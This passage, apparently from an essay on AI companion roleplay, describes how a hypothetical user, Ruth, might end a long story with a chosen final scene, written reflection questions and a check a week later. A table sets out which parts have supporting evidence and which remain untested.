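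Writing is the easiest form of debriefing to arrange. In 2006, Joanne Frattaroli combined 146 experiments on writing about personal experiences and found a small average benefit. This gives written debriefing some indirect support, though the participants weren't writing about roleplay. Simulation trainers also use private reflection. eCampusOntario's *Self debrief Plus Group Debrief* (2022) tells learners to answer questions alone straight after a virtual simulation, "while emotions are current", then bring their answers to a group discussion.

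The same order would suit AI roleplay. Ruth could write first, when nobody's reaction can shape what she says, and then decide whether to show any of it to her sister. Someone who goes over the same hurt every night should talk to a person instead, because more time alone with it may make things worse.

### A closing procedure for Ruth

Suppose Ruth decides after three months that Wil has learned enough to leave the workshop. Before the last scene, she tells the model out of character that the story is ending. Brandt should accept this, ask for nothing and raise no new problems. She edits his lines if necessary, and the scene comes out like this:

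> Wil rolls his tools in the oilcloth and puts the key on the bench. Brandt picks up the last book Wil bound, opens it flat and runs a thumb down the spine.
>
> "It'll do," he signs.
>
> Wil waits in case there is more. Brandt points at the window, where it has started to rain, and hands him a sheet of waxed paper for the book.
>
> Wil tucks it under his coat and goes down the hill towards the harbour. Behind him, Brandt lights the lamp and starts on the next job.

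Ruth types the last paragraph herself and doesn't ask for a reply, so the model can't continue the story by, for example, having Brandt run after Wil with a mysterious letter. Brandt has work to do, which may make it easier for her to leave him there.

Next, the platform could replace the chat with a plain page that has no text box or picture of Brandt and reads, "The story is saved. You were playing Wil. You are Ruth." If her app has no such page, she can close it, leave her phone in another room and sit down at the kitchen table with a pen. She says or signs her own name, which may feel silly, as it does to some larpers.

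She then answers five questions on paper and skips any she doesn't like:

1. What happened to Wil? (Three sentences at most, using "he" and not "I".)
2. What am I still feeling, and did it start with Wil, with Brandt or in my own life?
3. What do I want to keep from the story, and what do I want to leave there?
4. Is there anything I would like to tell or ask a real person?
5. What am I going to do for the rest of the evening?

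The limit on the first answer discourages Ruth from going over every painful detail, a precaution suggested by the trauma trials. The second question may be the hardest. She might begin by writing that she is sad for Wil, then realise that she has been waiting since March for her father to tell her that something was good enough. That realisation belongs in the fourth answer, and her sister is the obvious person to tell.

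The later check comes a week after the scene, because some larpers notice bleed only after a delay. Ruth asks herself whether she has reopened the story when she meant not to, lost sleep or cancelled plans over it, changed in a way she dislikes, or stayed upset. She puts the reminder in her calendar or asks her sister to call, rather than relying on a notification from the app, which would also draw her back to it. If any answer worries her, she should talk to someone she trusts, and to a doctor or therapist if the problem is serious or doesn't pass.

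| Step | Evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| A final scene that the user chooses | Forum posts link chosen, clearly final endings with closure | Whether writing one reduces harmful bleed |
| A goodbye without a hook | In experiments, people left sooner after a plain goodbye | Whether it changes later use or bleed |
| A change of screen | None | Whether it helps at all |
| Saying one's own name and using "he" for the character | Larpers' and therapists' experience | Whether it works better than simply stopping |
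| Five written questions | Small average benefits from other kinds of personal writing | These questions, and any use after AI roleplay |
| A check a week later | Larpers' accounts of delayed bleed | Whether it catches problems in time |

The full procedure takes about twenty minutes, which is too long to do every evening. On an ordinary night, Ruth could stop at a point where Brandt isn't waiting for an answer, put the phone down, say her name and ask herself only the second question. If the answer is the same several nights in a row, she can get out the paper without waiting for the story to end.
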